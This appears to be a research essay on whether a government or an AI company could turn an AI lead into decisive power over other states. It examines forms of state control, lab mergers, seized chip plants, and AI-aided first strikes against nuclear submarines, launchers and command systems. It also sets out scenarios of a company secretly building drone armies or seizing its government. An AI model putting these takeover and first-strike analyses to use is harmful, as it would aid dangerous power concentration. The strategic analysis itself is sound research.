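| Form of government control | What it means | Average estimate |
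|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates or merges two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system for the government | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalisation | The government takes over one company's project partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

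The openly coercive forms add up to 7%, a fifth of the total. Participants thought that the public and the companies' lobbyists would oppose nationalisation, and that there was little need to force companies to build what they were already trying to build. Five of the eleven said compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. The consortium was the most likely form, partly because its definition is so broad. It would also widen the leader's margin over the next rival the most, because it can bring several competitors under one direction.

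The organisers also gave participants data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting all the categories equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data.

The 34% figure excludes cases in which a government lets a company finish AIR-10 and then seizes it. This may be the most likely kind of takeover, since several participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after seeing what it could do. The estimate also doesn't cover whether AIR-10 would lead to a decisive advantage.

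### Governments as customers

Four participants expected the US government to let private companies lead, because of its pro-market principles or its lack of expertise. Private companies build most of the government's weapons, such as the fighter aircraft it buys from Lockheed Martin.

A customer can still have a lot of control. The US Air Force set the requirements for the F-22 fighter, and Congress banned its sale abroad, even to close allies. Lockheed could hardly ignore them, since it had no other buyer for the aircraft. An AI company can sell to the rest of the economy, so Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms. When the government is an ordinary customer, it lengthens such a company's lead only by adding to its income.

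The atomic bomb was an exception. The government owned the factories, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. After the war, Congress made bomb materials a government monopoly. This suggests that a government may insist on ownership once it believes a technology could decide a war. But no company was close to building a bomb in 1942, so the government did not have to take one from a private owner.

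### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if the United States and its allies combined their AI projects. They call the overall effect very unclear, but their best guess is that combining the projects would be bad.

Pooling compute would speed up the merged project, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing teams could cancel the gain. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the merger would make the United States much more likely to build AGI before China, because China would probably speed up too and try harder to steal the results.

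The merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could moderate that race without a merger. Companies also compete in useful ways, for example by looking for faults in one another's systems. If the merger did increase the lead over China, the project could use that lead to slow down later, when its AI was becoming dangerous, though the politicians who had created it to beat China might not allow this.

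A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on defending them. It is also a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and staff to protect than the separate companies would have had. The US government could instead require several companies to meet a high security standard, and they might accept the cost because the profits would be so large.

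Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. No other Western project could match the merged one or have the expertise to expose wrongdoing inside it. The merged project would also have little reason to sell its best AI, because it would have no competitors to lose customers to. Since a president's time is limited, a single project would get more of his attention than each of several would, and it would become more closely tied to the government. All of this would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

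They consider some safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a government monopoly could drop this policy whenever it liked, without losing business to rivals as a company would if it stopped selling. They have seen no plan that looks strong enough.

This analysis is a rough research note and does not calculate the chance of a decisive advantage, but it does show why the merger could raise that chance even without changing the lead over China. When several American companies are at about the same level, each can stop the others from dominating the world. After a merger, only foreign rivals could stop the combined project, and they are further behind.

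### Forced sales and foreign-owned firms

A government can normally take over only the part of a foreign AI project that is on its own territory. In 2024 Congress told the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok, or face a ban. A deal in January 2026 gave control of that business to a group of mostly American investors and left ByteDance with just under 20%. The new company licensed the app's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, whose engineers in China kept working on AI. A sale like this can deprive a rival of some income and data, but it hardly changes how far behind the rival is.

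The Dutch government had a harder time with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025, the government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over important company decisions without taking ownership, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court also suspended the Chinese chief executive.

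Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the chief executive remained suspended and the Chinese and Dutch halves of the company stayed in dispute. The Netherlands had gained control of the head office, but the business could not work without its Chinese half. An AI developer would be easier to divide, since the government might need only a copy of the model, but it would have to get that copy before the owners deleted it.

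### Captured chip plants

Taiwan, which China claims, is probably the most valuable target for annexation by force, because TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips there. If China captured TSMC's plants intact and could run them, it would no longer be short of AI chips, and the American lead in compute would start to disappear.

A state that seized TSMC's plants in Taiwan probably could not run them for long. The plants use machines from ASML and from American and Japanese companies, whose engineers supply parts, software and repairs. Much of the light-sensitive chemical used to make the chips comes from Japan, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would make the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact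 with partners abroad. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the plants' reliance on foreign suppliers supports his claim.

The remaining obstacle is the staff. TSMC's engineers know how to adjust hundreds of steps so that most of the chips work, and many might leave, refuse to cooperate or die in the war. The Soviet Union faced a milder version of this problem in July 1945, when it took over the German factory that had built the V-2 rocket. American troops had already removed parts for about a hundred rockets, and the chief designer, Wernher von Braun, had surrendered to the Americans with many of his colleagues. Soviet engineers recruited German specialists who had stayed behind. The capture helped them, but they did not fly their own copy of the V-2 until October 1948, more than three years later.

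Three years is a long time in AI, and the machines in a chip plant are much harder to replace than those in a rocket factory. The captured plants would therefore do little for China's AI projects in the period that matters for a decisive advantage, unless foreign suppliers kept working with them.

An invasion could still shorten the American lead by stopping the supply of new chips to the United States. American companies would keep the chips they had, but if their compute stopped growing while China doubled its own with chips made on the mainland, the American lead would shrink by about three months. China would have to double its compute during a war and under an embargo on the foreign machines its chip plants use.

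The United States would gain even less from seizing the plants, because its companies already buy most of TSMC's advanced AI chips.

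## Whether a technical lead can be turned into power over other states

Whoever has the leading AI project still has to make other states obey. This step may matter more than money or secrecy when comparing states with companies, because it is where a company starts furthest behind. The largest companies already outspend governments on AI, but none of them has an army. The United States has more than a million people in uniform, thousands of nuclear warheads, bases in dozens of countries, intelligence agencies that have studied its rivals for decades, and the legal authority to use them all. A company would have to buy these things, build them, or capture a government that has them.

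The main obstacle for a state or a company is that Russia and China could probably retaliate with their surviving nuclear weapons after even a very successful attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that this ability to launch a second strike limits what a leader in AI could demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times richer than North Korea, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the matters it cares about most. If AI leaves second strikes intact, its leading developer won't have a decisive strategic advantage over the countries that can launch them.

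### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Missile silos don't move, so the hard part is finding submarines and the trucks that carry missiles around Russia and China.

Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pimpale (2026) suggests in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions. Laser satellites could find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.

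The political scientist Michael Horowitz is more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that small drones have little power and can't easily send messages through water. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but even watching those would take a huge number of sensors, better batteries, and smaller electronics. The side hiding its submarines can use AI too. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point imagines drones that adjust their signatures to imitate a missile submarine.

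Mobile launchers seem easier to find, because AI is good at picking out a known kind of vehicle in a large collection of images, but a launcher can move before a missile lands. In the 30 minutes that a missile takes to fly between continents, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that a submarine close to the coast could fire a missile that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would cut the area to about 140 square kilometres. The defender could respond with decoys, tunnels, or just netting over the roads.

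Pimpale thinks this kind of attack could become realistic by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. A company could build part of the search system, since SpaceX already operates most of the world's working satellites. But destroying hardened silos requires a nearly direct hit, preferably with a nuclear weapon, and governments control the material for nuclear weapons.

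The fastest version of this route might need hardly any new hardware. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Better AI could search them for launchers without any visible change that would alert a rival. Close cooperation could combine the government's intelligence files with the best AI, which private companies have, and give them a capability that neither would have alone. This is one of the better reasons to think state involvement makes a decisive advantage more likely.

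### Missile defence

An attacker that could shoot down the surviving missiles would not need its first strike to be as thorough. This takes sensors, rockets and a great many interceptors as well as AI. The defence has less than half an hour to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and some will be decoys, which are cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

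Situational Awareness is much more optimistic. It expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and points out that Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of the 300 missiles Iran launched in a 2024 attack. More than half of those were slow drones or cruise missiles, though, and Israel is a small country to defend.

Pimpale's case rests on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors runs out of money first, but if the interceptor costs $100,000, the side building missiles does. The example depends on a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price, and he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile.

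Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to get from Pimpale's evidence, the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and office work such as finance and law takes another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the fall would have to come from cheaper parts and factory work. Pimpale gives the example of a satellite's star tracker, which can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

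A missile defence system takes years to build and is hard to hide, so rivals would have time to add warheads or find other ways to deliver them. A company could make the interceptors, as defence contractors do now, but it would need its government's permission to launch tens of thousands of them into orbit. A company would also have less use for them than a state, because they would mainly protect a country.

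### Cyber attacks on command systems

An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. Hacking needs no factories, so it could be the fastest of these routes. But it needs detailed knowledge of some of the world's most secret networks and lasting access to them, and the defender might discover that access and take it for the start of a war.

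A company would have its best chance with hacking, because the companies that build frontier models have some of the best hacking tools. Pimpale thinks even these tools are unlikely to break into warning systems outright, but he expects AI like Anthropic's Mythos to help an attacker confuse or delay those systems. A company would still lack the spies and intercepted communications that could reveal how the networks are arranged.

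Governments have also prepared for losing contact with their forces. American nuclear command uses more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on the authority to launch if the leadership stops responding. A cyber attack would therefore mostly give the attacker time for other attacks, and a company acting alone would have no missiles or submarines to carry them out.

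### Drones in very large numbers

*Situational Awareness* describes a scenario in which millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slip into a country, find its nuclear weapons and sabotage them. Ukraine carried out a much cruder version of this in June 2025, when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy long-range bombers on their airfields. One analyst quoted in Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* put the cost of a drone at $500. Russia had said that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it didn't use nuclear weapons.

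The raid is good evidence that cheap weapons can damage a nuclear power's forces, and that such attacks don't always lead to nuclear war. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of an arsenal to hit, and Ukraine's security service needed about a year and a half to prepare. Drones also need batteries, explosives, and some way to get within range. If robots and the factories that make them doubled in number about once a year, as in Davidson's estimate, going from a thousand drones to a billion would take around 20 years. Doubling every month would cut that to 20 months.

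Private companies already make autonomous weapons for governments, and a company with robot factories could secretly make its own. Those weapons might be enough to seize one capital, as in Forethought's scenario. To threaten Russia and China as well, the company would have to get drones across their borders and near hundreds of military sites without an intelligence service to help.

### Why 95% might not be enough

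Winter-Levy and Lalwani's most persuasive argument is that nobody can test a first strike on the real target. A navy can practise following one submarine, but it can't find out whether it would catch all of them at once without starting the war. Similarly, an attacker can test malware on a copy of the enemy's network, but the copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original.

The podcast's written summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), says even a 95% effective first strike would not change the situation. Winter-Levy used 90% in the interview. Suppose these figures are the share of warheads the attacker destroys. A country with 200 warheads would then have ten left after a 95% effective strike, enough to destroy the centres of ten cities. The table adds missile defences that stop each surviving warhead 90% or 99% of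 the time, assuming interceptions are independent.

| Share destroyed | Warheads left | Chance that none gets through, 90% defence | Chance that none gets through, 99% defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 2 | 81% | 98% |

Even if a strike destroys all but ten of a rival's warheads, or 95% of them, and the attacker's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one left, the attacker has about one chance in ten of losing at least one city. The American system against long-range missiles has hit its target in only a little over half of its tests. Far more than ten warheads could also survive if the strike misses a single submarine, which may carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy.

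The defender can also build more weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia all want to improve their arsenals, including by deploying more weapons. If the country in the example doubled its arsenal to 400 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 20.

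Some strategists think a first strike can still serve a purpose even if a few enemy warheads survive it. They favour "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, and see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States could limit its losses to two cities, they might take American threats more seriously and give way without a war. Winter-Levy argues that how much damage a country will accept is a political question, not a technical one. A leader who would accept the loss of two cities needs a much less effective weapon than one who would accept no losses.

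### If military science moved ten times faster

*AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), is less confident about the future of submarines. It considers what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. After a decade at that speed, in 2040, the technology would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, detection technology would be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's planned service.

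The tenfold figure is only an illustration. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and no sound way to project them. But the physics is plausible. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the small magnetic disturbances that a metal hull causes, and superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for them, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

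Faster science also helps the side trying to hide, if it has comparable AI. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader's abilities improve faster than other states can adapt. He and Lalwani accept that an extremely fast takeoff could change their conclusion, but they expect armies and governments to take much longer to test and adopt a weapon than AI takes to invent it. Many of the officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed also thought adoption mattered most.

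China is about six to eight months behind in AI, while the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's account would take until the mid-2030s to build. Unless the leader stayed ahead for most of that period, or sped up its factories as much as its research, China would have similar AI long before the system was ready and could use it to design countermeasures.

Two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they were still making the argument 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. No country has attempted a first strike, so their claim is untested. But the lack of an attempt suggests that better sensors and more accurate missiles have not made any government confident that one would succeed. Deterrence will probably survive a lead of a few months if progress is gradual. If AI compresses decades of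 military research and manufacturing into those months, nobody has good evidence on whether deterrence would survive.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, but it didn't dominate the world in that time, or even always get its way in Europe. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but the Soviet Union kept up the blockade for almost eleven months. It lifted the blockade after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

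The simplest explanation is that America had too few bombs. Historians usually put the American stockpile at nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* cites a 1945 military study which estimated that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs. Air force planners wanted at least 123 in stock, presumably because they expected to lose many on the way. American bombers also had to take off from places such as Britain to reach Moscow. The B-36, which could fly much further, arrived in 1948 but was not fully operational until 1951. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, and concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

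An attack would also have had serious consequences for the United States and its allies. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response. Even if the bombing had worked, the United States would have needed a very large army to occupy the Soviet Union.

Many Americans were unwilling to attack first in any case. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic in advocating it because Americans believed in never striking first. When the navy secretary openly called for a war to compel peace in 1950, the government disowned his speech. The air force also suspended the head of its war college that year after he made similar remarks.

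By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few ways to deliver them to American cities. The United States still didn't attack, and a shortage of bombs can't explain why. President Eisenhower objected to the number of people who would die, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." His objection was partly practical and partly moral, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

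The shortage therefore best explains American restraint during the monopoly years, while cost and unwillingness explain more of what came later. The United States probably didn't have a decisive strategic advantage before 1949, so its restraint in those years is weak evidence of how a state with one would behave.

The US nuclear monopoly is better evidence that owning a unique weapon isn't enough to gain power over other states. The owner also needs to make the weapon in large numbers, deliver it, and control what is left after using it. AI could help with all of that, particularly if robots did the manufacturing and policing. The owner may also misjudge how long its lead will last. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet test of 1949 surprised even the Americans who had forecast it more or less correctly.

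### Who is freer to use an advantage

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale thinks an advantage should count as decisive only if its holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and might plausibly choose to. Under this definition, a weapon that killed 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. But a country could also gain or lose a decisive advantage in an election while its weapons stayed the same, so it is clearer to ask separately what a government or a company could do and whether it would do it.

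An elected government needs many people's cooperation to use an advantage over other states. Voters, courts, allies and military officers can object, and some of them can refuse to help. A government without elections or independent courts faces fewer limits, and obedient AI soldiers would remove some of the remaining limits in any country. A company's leaders may need to persuade only a board and a few engineers, and they can adopt a new technology faster than an army can. But they have no lawful way to attack a foreign country, and their own government can arrest them for trying.

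A government can show a new weapon to its rivals and make demands, perhaps without ever firing it. Pimpale calls this a "public capability" and thinks that usually only states can have one. If an AI company revealed that it owned a drone army, the police or the armed forces would act against it, so it would have to keep the army secret and attack by surprise. Pimpale expects secret capabilities to do more harm, because their owners can benefit from them only by using them.

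A company that attacked another state would also endanger its home country. If an American company disabled part of China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would probably assume that Washington had ordered it, and any retaliation would fall on the United States. The American government would therefore have a strong reason to stop the company even if it expected the attack to succeed.

Winning a war also doesn't guarantee control afterwards. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology and still lost. A state has diplomats, soldiers and officials with experience of running occupied territory, while a modern AI company would have to build this workforce or rely on its AI. A company whose leaders first took over their own government would be an exception, because they would gain its nuclear weapons, intelligence files and legal authority.
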